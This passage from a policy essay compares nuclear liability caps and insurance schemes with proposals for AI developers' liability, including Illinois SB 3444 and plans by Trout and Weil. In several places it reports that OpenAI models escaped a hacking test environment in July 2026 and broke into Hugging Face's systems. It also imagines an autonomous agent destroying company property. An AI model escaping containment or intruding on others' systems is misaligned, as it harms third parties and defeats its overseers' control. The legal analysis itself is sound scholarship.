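Otherwise, TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt. Japanese contributions to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2012 volume explain that victims' claims would then have ranked equally with those of ordinary creditors and behind those of TEPCO's secured bondholders. Suppose a bankrupt utility has assets worth ¥10 trillion and owes ¥5 trillion to secured bondholders, ¥5 trillion to other creditors and ¥10 trillion to accident victims. The bondholders take the first ¥5 trillion. The other creditors and the victims share the rest, and each receives a third of what they are owed. The victims can claim all their losses if the utility's liability is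 unlimited, but they still recover only a third because unlimited liability gives their claims no priority.

### What victims in Fukushima did not recover

TEPCO's first claim form was 60 pages long and came with a 160-page guide. TEPCO asked for receipts and proof of income, which many people had left behind when they fled. It simplified the process after strong criticism. Victims who disagreed with its offers could go to a separate government mediation centre, which has received about 30,000 applications and settled about 80% of them, according to 鎌田.

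Payments also varied greatly between groups. In TEPCO's 2025 record, the average payment was about ¥225,000 per voluntary evacuation case and about ¥3.1 million per case for other individuals. Voluntary evacuees generally had smaller losses, and one person could have several cases, so the averages do not prove that either group received too little.

Lawyers and scholars in Miyazaki's book object that the compensation scheme did not treat the destruction of a community as a loss in its own right. At the end of 2020, more than three years after the government had lifted most of the evacuation order for the town of Namie, only 1,554 of its roughly 16,700 registered residents lived there. A shopkeeper who returned might have received full compensation for the shop and still have had hardly any customers. TEPCO maintained that it had finished compensating such businesses and that their later difficulties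 were unrelated to the accident.

In March 2022 Japan's Supreme Court upheld damages of ¥1.4 billion for about 3,700 Fukushima victims, an average of roughly ¥380,000 each. Their group lawsuits against TEPCO were the first to reach a final decision, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*.

In June 2022 the same court ruled that the state was not liable for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers. Lower courts still follow this ruling. On September 2, 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees but rejected their case against the government, as Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported. The evacuees did not have to prove that TEPCO had been negligent.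 The state finances the compensation because parliament chose to support TEPCO, not because the courts found the state at fault.

TEPCO's former executives have not had to pay either. Shareholders sued them on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, far more than they could have paid. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because it found that they had not had enough reason to foresee such a large tsunami.

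### Would the state have paid anyway?

The four accidents compare as follows:

| Accident | Legal limit on liability | Cover required in advance | Compensation | Who supplied the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | $560 million | $140 million | $71 million, including legal costs | Insurers |
| Chernobyl | No working liability law | None | No reliable total | Soviet and successor states, and some foreign governments |
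| Tokaimura | None | ¥1 billion | ¥15.4 billion | Insurers (6.5%), then JCO and its parent |
| Fukushima | None | ¥120 billion | About ¥11.7 trillion by September 2026 | The state at first, with later contributions from TEPCO, other utilities and customers |

These four cases are too few and too different to support a general rule. The losses at Three Mile Island were too small to test the cap, Chernobyl had no private operator, and the Tokaimura plant was not a power station. Fukushima was the only accident whose losses exceeded what a private operator could pay. Its operator, TEPCO, supplied electricity to Tokyo, so the government had reasons to rescue it that were unrelated to the victims. None of the four accidents caused losses above a cap, so they do not show whether a legislature would pay victims for losses above one.

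Still, Fukushima gives defenders of caps a good argument. Japan had rejected a cap, but the state ended up financing the compensation anyway. Suzuki, a Japanese expert quoted in Engineering News' *Who will pay for SA nuclear accidents, asks Japanese expert*, observed that the law required TEPCO to pay for everything, but the government then had to lend it the money. The nuclear industry openly expects something similar, and the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* says governments realized that beyond a certain level the risk "had to be socialized". On this view, a cap only sets out in advance a transfer that a very large accident would force on the state with or without one.

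Writing down what a state underwrites would let it charge for that commitment, as Switzerland does. Japan collected ¥36 million a year for its ¥120 billion of cover, but nothing for the trillions of yen it later had to advance.

The American cap releases the companies from damages above the limit but doesn't oblige the state to pay them. By February 2021 TEPCO had paid about ¥9.7 trillion, or $92 billion at the time, for the Fukushima accident. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site at $47.8 billion. American victims would have a legal right to about half of the $92 billion and would need Congress to approve the rest. In Japan, victims could still win judgments against TEPCO 15 years after the accident.

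The other reply is that unlimited liability uses up the owners' money before anyone else's. Suppose an accident causes ¥12 trillion in damage and the operator's owners could pay ¥3 trillion before the company failed. Without a cap, the owners lose ¥3 trillion and the state has to pay the remaining ¥9 trillion. With a cap of ¥120 billion, the owners keep ¥2.88 trillion of that money, and taxpayers or victims bear ¥11.88 trillion of the damage.

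Fukushima supports this only partly. TEPCO's shareholders lost control of the company and their claim to much of its future profit. But the rescue kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy, so they kept their shares, and bondholders avoided the losses that bankruptcy might have caused. The Japanese government could have made the owners and lenders pay first by letting the company fail, guaranteeing the victims' claims and keeping the power stations running under new ownership, but it decided that this would be too disruptive.

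Tokaimura is better evidence for the reply, because the loss was 15 times the required insurance but JCO's parent, Sumitomo Metal Mining, could still afford it. The owners paid without a taxpayer rescue. If the law had capped JCO's liability at its ¥1 billion of insurance, victims or the state would have borne the other ¥14.4 billion unless Sumitomo Metal Mining had chosen to pay it. For a loss of that size, a cap would have created a transfer rather than formalized one that was going to happen anyway.

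## AI developers: the insurance they can buy and the limits proposed for them

In October 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance against new kinds of AI risk, according to press reports. Its rival Anthropic has agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case that involved no physical injury. Both figures appear in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The largest AI developers are in much the same position as reactor builders in 1957, when insurers offered far less cover than a serious accident might require.

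### The cover on sale

A few specialist insurers sell policies for AI risks. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that insures AI agents, offers up to $50 million. The reinsurer Munich Re has the same limit on its policy for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. A $50 million policy would pay 5% of a $1 billion loss.

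The report also quotes George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, as saying that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the filing as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies write such warnings cautiously, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this is not a forecast. But Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

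Anthropic's resources are far larger than its insurance is likely to be. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is about five times what the whole American nuclear industry would owe after one reactor accident. Anthropic will presumably spend much of the money on computing, and a disaster could quickly destroy the company's value. Still, a liability cap that seems high for a reactor owner could be well below what a developer like Anthropic could pay.

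Insurers keep their limits low mainly because many claims could arrive at once, and ordinary insurance relies on most policyholders having no loss in a given year. A reactor accident happens at one site, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model, and one defect could harm all their customers in the same week. If 1,000 businesses each hold a $50 million policy, a single fault could lead to $50 billion in claims.

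Insurers also struggle to judge the risk. They often cannot tell which models a customer uses or how carefully the customer uses them. Developers now withhold some of their most capable models from general release, so insurers cannot examine those models. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

New policies continue to appear. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It may cover claims from outsiders for injury or property damage, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Buyers need to read such policies closely, because some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose and others exclude any "black-box" system the customer cannot explain, according to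 Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The black-box exclusion could apply to almost any advanced model, since Anthropic itself concedes developers cannot fully control what their models do.

### Exclusions with no fund behind them

Most businesses that use AI rely on general liability policies that have no terms specific to it, but insurers are starting to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude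 AI.

These numbers overstate how much cover has disappeared, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Some of the exclusions are very broad. W. R. Berkley's would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

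American home and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Congress created a fund to pay those claims. No such fund exists for AI. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient and the hospital's policy excludes AI, the patient can collect only from the hospital's own assets or from whoever else is legally responsible.

The hospital may recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in intellectual property claims. A hospital that paid $200,000 in that period and lost a $20 million lawsuit could recover at most 1% of the loss. The cap does not bind the injured patient, who never agreed to it and can still sue OpenAI under ordinary law.

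Some victims are neither customers of the AI developer nor customers of its customers. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing to strengthen defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

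### Nuclear liability rules for AI disasters

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes treating a frontier AI developer much like a reactor operator. His rules would apply after a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define it by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of a weapon or the kind of target, such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap set by law, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage.

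Trout's form of channelling, unlike that in nuclear law, would place liability on the developer and protect the business that runs the model. He argues that the developer can usually prevent an accident more cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous and users have less influence over them. The argument is strong when a model escapes during the developer's own tests, as at Hugging Face, but weaker when a business connects a model to dangerous equipment without basic checks, because channelling would free that business from liability for its own carelessness.

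Trout wants the cap to be well above what the developer could pay. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks they would mainly scale back their activity. A $200 billion policy would be 4,000 times the size of the largest specialist policies, so his plan depends on insurers pooling their capacity on a scale that no one has attempted for AI.

Trout also intends compulsory insurance to counter overconfidence. The company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and without the requirement it would win business from more cautious rivals. An outside insurer would set its premium, so the price would not depend on its managers' optimism. For risks that no insurer could cover, Trout proposes government reinsurance or indemnity, the subject of a companion paper on the government as insurer of last resort.

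Trout later joined AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) states that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. He now favours a mutual, an insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, which would charge each member according to its risk. If developers refused to form one, the government could make cover compulsory and press insurers into a joint company similar to American Nuclear Insurers. In his longer 2025 article, he also proposes barring developers from meeting the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Such a subsidiary sets aside the parent's own money, and no independent party judges the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives.

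Trout argues that AI disasters are not too uncertain to price, since nuclear insurers priced a new risk well. By the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which he says was the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The comparison supports him less if the insurers were counting incidents less severe than the core melts in the government's figure. He adds that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which nobody can do with a reactor. Such tests can reveal how a model fails, but not how much damage a failure would do once millions of people use the model.

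### An industry pool and a federal backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report, argues that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Its 37 authors included staff of AIUC and other insurance businesses, along with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. Many of them therefore work for companies that would sell or need the cover. For catastrophes, the report suggests a mutual insurer for developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, special liability rules and government backstops.

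The report, as CSIS describes it, sketches a nuclear-style scheme with about $500 million of private cover and, above that, an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. These amounts are close to those in the Price-Anderson Act, but the pool would have far fewer members. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion after an accident at any of them, or 24 times the Act's maximum charge per reactor. Each would therefore have a strong reason to watch its rivals. A large developer could probably afford the $4 billion, but a smaller one might fail in the same crisis and leave its share unpaid.

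If liability ended at the top of the pool, the limit would be about $20.5 billion, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. That would be a low cap for the richest AI developers, so a legislature could not simply copy the nuclear amounts. It could avoid the problem by creating the pool and leaving the developer liable for damages above it.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses beyond what the industry's money covers, but to introduce it in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because nobody can yet estimate how often losses happen or how large they are. Congress would also have to define which events qualified. As a warning, the paper cites a cyber insurance dispute worth about $1.4 billion, in which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war covered a 2017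 cyberattack.

Under the present Price-Anderson Act, if losses from an accident at a large reactor exceed the industry pool, Congress promises only to consider further help. CSIS presents the Act as a model in which the federal government backs the pool, which was true of the early Act. A guaranteed federal layer for AI would therefore give victims more than the present Act gives people living near a large reactor, at greater cost to taxpayers.

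CSIS also says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance developed well and the backstop was never triggered. As with Price-Anderson, though, a promise to cover disasters is valuable even in years when none occurs. A healthy market in $50 million policies would not prevent a $100 billion loss, so the government could still have to pay. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensing private organizations to check AI systems, sponsored the paper, which makes such licensing one of its four recommendations.

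### Proposals that leave liability uncapped

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also wants compulsory insurance, but without legal immunity for the developer. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026), he argues that insurers would assess developers honestly because they would pay the claims if they misjudged the risk. Unlike Trout, he does not expect this to work for the most extreme risks, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the insurer has little more at stake than a paid auditor. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A $20 billion pool would cover about 0.125% of such a loss.

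For uninsurable risks, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. The damages would be large enough to make the developer take account of the disaster it nearly caused. Shavell's model of the judgment-proof company shows how this could work. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L its total cost, y the most the developer could pay and q the yearly chance of a near miss. The damages for each near miss should then be

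D = p(L − y) / q

Suppose a developer's way of testing models carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average loss is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $100 billion would bear only $100 million of that. If the same practice leads to a near miss one year in ten, damages of $9 billion for each near miss would add the other $900 million a year.

The formula needs an estimate of p, which experts could not agree on even for reactors. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. Even if it works, it makes a disaster less likely but sets aside no money for the victims. Weil therefore discusses other tools for losses too large to insure, including public backstops and making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as the nuclear pool does with reactor operators.

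The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, proposes strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to show what went wrong inside a model they cannot inspect. If several developers had worked on the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and alter it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

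The bill exempts businesses that only use or distribute the model, and it cancels contracts that make them cover the developer's losses. Trout's plan is similar in this respect, but the summary of the bill mentions neither a cap nor compulsory insurance. Victims would have a right to full compensation, but they would not receive all of it if their losses exceeded the developer's assets. Shavell's analysis suggests that strict liability alone also gives a developer too little reason to be careful when it could cause losses larger than its assets.

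Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, question whether AI has an insurance problem that needs special legislation. In May 2026 they argued that fears of uninsurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two expect a separate market to grow as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, and the new policies from AIUC, Cowbell and others support them there. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and none of these policies has a limit close to the losses from a catastrophe. Their argument may therefore not extend to something like an engineered disease.

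### The Illinois liability shield

The clearest attempt to limit developers' liability was Illinois bill SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 and OpenAI supported. The bill, titled the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was a liability shield rather than a cap. Under it, a developer would owe nothing for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met certain safety conditions.

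The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

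To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on its safety tests. It could skip these steps if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting European Union safety requirements or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The bill did not require insurance or create a fund for victims.

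The shield would have protected negligent developers. Suppose a developer's negligence led an AI agent, acting on its own, to break into companies' computers and destroy $900 million worth of property. Under ordinary law the developer could owe the full amount. If the damage reached $1 billion, a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing, and the victims would have to sue someone else to recover their losses.

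OpenAI told Wired that it supported approaches like this because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Quartz, 2026). The required protocols and reports might have improved safety. But a state can require them without removing liability, and a developer that had met the conditions would have had less financial reason to do more. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill, so not all developers sought this protection.

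The bill did not reach a vote in the full Senate. The Senate extended the deadline three times and then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted a different law that requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. State officials enforce the law, and it creates no new right for victims to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

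### Certification as a defence in court

Other bills would give legal protection to developers that pass a private safety check. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, proposed shielding developers from accident lawsuits if they met the standards of a state-accredited body. Sources disagree on whether it became law. Weil wrote in July 2026 that it had failed, CSIS later treated it as still under consideration, and some reports in September said it had become law. This paragraph describes the proposal, which may differ from any final text.

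Ohio's House Bill 628 would presume that a certified developer is not liable for the kinds of harm the certifier had checked for. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the certifier, or hid a serious risk it discovered later. Proof of an ordinary mistake would not be enough, so the developer would be almost fully protected from many victims' claims. The bill was still in committee in early August. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a pilot due to begin in July 2027, in which certification counts as evidence in the developer's favour but does not decide the case.

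Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their certifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state would license the certifiers and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar certifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a certifier could still lose business by being strict. It would also lose nothing directly when a certified model harmed someone, whereas an insurer would have to pay.

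The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Weil says an amendment would be needed to connect those audits to insurance. An earlier draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A provision like that might block a state law imposing strict liability on developers, but CSIS says the boundary between laws on development and laws on use remains unsettled.

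Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed any liability exemption for AI companies when he testified before the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026. He said that the companies were asking for one, and that the best guarantee of safety was to hold the creators of AI liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. His description of the companies' request fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill better than the proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a few days earlier. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which would let companies discuss safety and need not reduce what they owe to victims. Bessent did not address a scheme that combined a liability cap with compulsory insurance and a fund.

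### Four schemes compared

The last row of the table applies each scheme to a case where an AI model causes $100 billion in harm to outsiders and its developer was careless but not reckless. The Price-Anderson column uses the Act's terms for a large reactor, and the AIUC column assumes a $20 billion pool.

| | Price-Anderson | Trout's 2024 plan | AIUC sketch | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
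| Fault | Victims need not prove it after a severe release; otherwise state law decides | Victims need not prove it | No rule specified; special liability rules are an option | Developer pays only if it was reckless or acted intentionally, provided it met the safety conditions |
| Limit on liability | About $16.3 billion | Well above what the developer could pay | None specified | No liability at all if the shield applies |
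| Compulsory cover | $500 million per site | Yes | About $500 million of private cover; no mandate specified | None |
| Industry pool | Up to $165.9 million per reactor | Insurers pool their capacity, or developers form a mutual | Low tens of billions | None |
| State layer | Congress considers further help | Government reinsurance or indemnity for uninsurable risks | Backstop suggested; amount not specified | None |
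| What victims of a $100 billion loss receive | About $16.3 billion, plus whatever Congress votes | Full payment if the cap and insurance are large enough | About $20.5 billion, plus any state money or further liability | Nothing from the developer |

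## Whether a cap for AI developers would concede that the risk is nonreciprocal

If an AI developer asks for a liability cap, critics can accuse it of admitting that its models endanger the public. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer asks for a cap because its models could cause more harm than it could pay for.
2. Much of that harm would fall on outsiders.
3. Those outsiders do nothing that endangers the developer to a comparable degree.
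4. A developer that asks for the cap, or a legislature that grants it, therefore admits that the risk is nonreciprocal.

The first three statements may all be true of frontier AI. But a company can ask for a cap without accepting that outsiders would bear most of the harm, or that they impose no similar risk on the company. Similarly, a homeowner who buys extra fire insurance admits that the house could burn down, but doesn't admit that the neighbours are careless.

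### What developers and legislators would be admitting

A developer may want a cap to pay less, even if it could pay in full. The failed Illinois bill would have protected developers once property damage reached $1 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to pay more than that to settle a copyright case. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that it feared bankruptcy.

A developer can also ask for a cap while insisting that its models are safe. Duke Power did much the same in the 1970s, when it told Congress that it considered the risk of an accident tiny but that others needed reassurance. Another reason to ask for a cap is the price of insurance. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one because the risks are so large and uncertain, and that AI's wider benefits justify keeping cover affordable. A developer that agreed would be conceding that the risk is hard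 to insure, but not that it is nonreciprocal.

Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI developers have publicly pledged to reduce the risk of severe misuse. Companies that signed White House commitments in 2023 promised to test, among other things, whether their systems could make weapons easier to develop. Most victims of such weapons would be outsiders, so these promises come closer than a request for a cap to admitting that developers endanger outsiders. But they do not compare this risk with any that outsiders impose on developers.

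Treating a request for a cap as an admission that the risk is nonreciprocal could also give developers a reason to tell legislators less about the worst that could happen. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because a record of what they knew can help a victim win punitive damages.

A legislature that caps liability accepts that claims might exceed the cap, or at least that investors fear they might, since the cap would otherwise serve no purpose. Legislators may want to attract investment, or they may accept the cap in exchange for compulsory insurance. They would concede that the risk is nonreciprocal only if they gave that as a reason for the cap. The stated purposes of the 1957 Price-Anderson Act were to protect the public and encourage the industry, and neither amounts to that concession.

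Neither kind of admission would settle whether the risk is nonreciprocal. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that the nuclear cap does not limit the risk of harm. The cap also does not change who imposes that risk on whom. If frontier models endanger people who cannot endanger developers in return, the models did so before anyone proposed a cap.

### Limits on liability in other industries

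An American law of 1851 usually lets a shipowner limit its liability for an accident to the value of the ship afterwards, plus the freight it was due to earn, if the owner had no part in or knowledge of the fault that caused the accident. Suppose two tankers in the same harbour could each do $2 billion of damage to the other, and neither owner could pay that much. Both owners would want the limit, even though the risk between them is reciprocal.

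The same law can apply when the victims are bystanders. In 2024 the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore and killed six road workers. The ship's owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million. The road workers had not endangered the ship, but its owner relied on the same rule that would apply to a collision between two tankers, so the limit alone does not show whether the risk was reciprocal.

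Air travel once had separate liability limits for passengers and bystanders. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death to about $8,300, unless the airline committed wilful misconduct. Judge McMillan rejected the comparison with reactors because passengers had chosen to fly. The Rome Convention of 1952 dealt with the one-way risk to people under a flight path. It made the aircraft's operator strictly liable to them, up to a limit that depended on the aircraft's weight.

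The United States limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines because of the vaccines' benefits. Since 1986, families have had to take most claims first to a no-fault fund financed by a tax on each dose. Ramakrishnan thinks liability had probably driven some very useful vaccines off the market, and he cites research crediting the legal protection with reviving the market. The injured child is a patient, not a bystander, and vaccination also protects other people from disease. AI developers could make a similar case for a cap based on benefits their customers don't pay for. They might be wrong about the size of those benefits, but the argument would not depend on who endangers whom.

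Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A post may harm another user or someone who has never visited the site. Congress acted because a website could face lawsuits over many posts and might respond by removing lawful ones, not because a single post could bankrupt it. So a limit on liability does not always imply even that a single accident could be very large.

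The American rules for commercial space launches separate bystanders from participants most clearly. Under a 1988 law, a licensed launch company must carry up to $500 million of insurance against claims from uninvolved people. The government may pay claims above the required insurance, up to a further limit, if Congress provides the money. The law also requires the company, its contractors and its customers to sign "reciprocal" waivers, in which each agrees to bear its own losses.

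| Limit | Who the victims are | Insurance or fund for them | Must they prove fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, 1851 | Other ships, customers and bystanders | None under the law itself | Usually |
| Airline passengers, 1929 | Customers | None under the treaty | No, but the airline could escape liability by proving that it had taken all necessary measures |
| Aircraft damage on the ground, 1952 | Bystanders | Countries may require insurance | No |
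| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Patients | Fund from a tax on doses | No, for claims on the fund |
| Space launches, 1988 | Bystanders (participants waive their claims) | Compulsory insurance, then possible government money | Depends on other law |
| Websites, 1996 | Users and outsiders | None | Fault usually makes no difference |

Legislatures have capped liability for harm to customers, fellow participants and bystanders. Nonreciprocal risks also exist without caps. A company that blasts rock near houses imposes one, but the possible damage is usually small enough for ordinary insurance. A cap is therefore evidence that someone expected claims to be too large, too numerous or too hard to insure, but whether the risk is nonreciprocal needs separate proof.

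### Laws that protect bystanders more than participants

Strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund does not by itself show that legislators saw a risk as one-way. Most American states make drivers buy insurance, although drivers impose similar risks on one another. The vaccine fund pays patients. Workers' compensation combines liability without fault, compulsory insurance and limited payments, and it covers employees.

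A law that protects bystanders more than participants in the same activity is better evidence. A 1972 treaty on damage from space objects requires a country that launches a rocket to pay for damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. If the rocket damages another country's spacecraft in orbit, the launching country pays only if it was at fault. The treaty follows the distinction between one-way and shared risks almost exactly, and it has no cap.

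Fletcher found the same distinction in a leading summary of American accident law, under which aircraft owners were strictly liable for damage on the ground but not for collisions in the air. American courts have not followed this distinction consistently. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) cites research showing that most suits over ground damage are decided on the basis of negligence.

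Shavell also rejects limiting strict liability to one-way risks. He favours it for dangerous activities in general, because it encourages precautions that courts cannot check and discourages people from doing too much of something dangerous. A driver who must pay for every cyclist he hits has a reason to stay off his phone even if nobody could prove he was using it. Legislators could therefore make AI developers strictly liable to prevent accidents, without taking a view on reciprocity. However, Shavell does not propose strict liability for collisions between cars, because each driver often suffers harm. His examples are drivers who hit pedestrians, hunters who shoot hikers and railways that spill chemicals, and in most of these the danger runs mainly one way.

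A negligence rule would not prove that legislators thought the risk reciprocal either. Ramakrishnan applies the problem of judgment-proof companies to a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. The developer can choose a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Only a negligence rule gives it a reason to choose the safer release, because that choice might persuade a jury that it had been careful. A legislator could prefer negligence for that reason and still think that the public faces a one-way risk.

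With these qualifications, Trout's plan and the Illinois bill support opposite answers to this question. Legislators who adopted Trout's combination of strict liability and compulsory insurance would treat outsiders, at least up to the cap, as Fletcher thought victims of a nonreciprocal risk should be treated. If they also left accidents between rival developers to ordinary negligence law, the difference in treatment would be hard to explain without some idea of nonreciprocal risk.

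Under the Illinois bill, outsiders would have had no such protection, even against some careless developers. The bill evidently allowed for the possibility that AI might kill 100 people, but it treated such deaths as a risk that the public has to accept, much as drivers accept the ordinary dangers of the road. In effect, it denied that the risk is nonreciprocal.

Removing the cap from Trout's plan would not weaken the evidence that its supporters saw the risk as nonreciprocal. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, whose summary includes strict liability but mentions no cap, provides much the same evidence. If legislators kept only the cap and dropped strict liability and compulsory insurance, hardly any evidence would remain.

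### Fletcher's test applied to frontier AI

The legal scholar Anat Lior has done the most to apply the reciprocity test to AI. In *The AI Accident Network*, she combines it with network theory, which studies how people and things connect. In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization* (2021), she argues for strict liability. To the objection that it would leave a few rich companies in control of the market, she replies that the market is already concentrating for other reasons and that insurance could help small companies bear the cost.

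Trout extends this approach to catastrophic risks. He writes that if they materialize, AI systems "will certainly have generated" a risk disproportionate to anything the victims did. He infers the risk from the harm too quickly. A collision between two careful drivers may kill one and leave the other unhurt, even though each endangered the other equally. The test has to compare the risks the two sides posed to each other before the accident.

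On that comparison, the result depends on the victim. Two developers that both test models able to break into computers endanger each other, as two aircraft in the same airspace do. Fletcher reasoned that a victim who adds an excessive risk of his own makes the risks reciprocal again, so a business that gives a model control of dangerous machinery without basic checks would have a weak claim. A hospital patient or a household with no connection to the developer has a strong claim, because nothing they ordinarily do could cause the developer comparable harm.

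Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, is a harder case. It takes part in the AI industry and imposes some risk on other participants, since a malicious file on its site could harm a developer that downloaded it. But storing files is very different from running software that can break into other companies' systems. Even between participants, Fletcher would allow a claim if one of them had carelessly exceeded the usual level of risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the tests as having few safeguards and notes that OpenAI did not realize its part in the breach for nearly a week.

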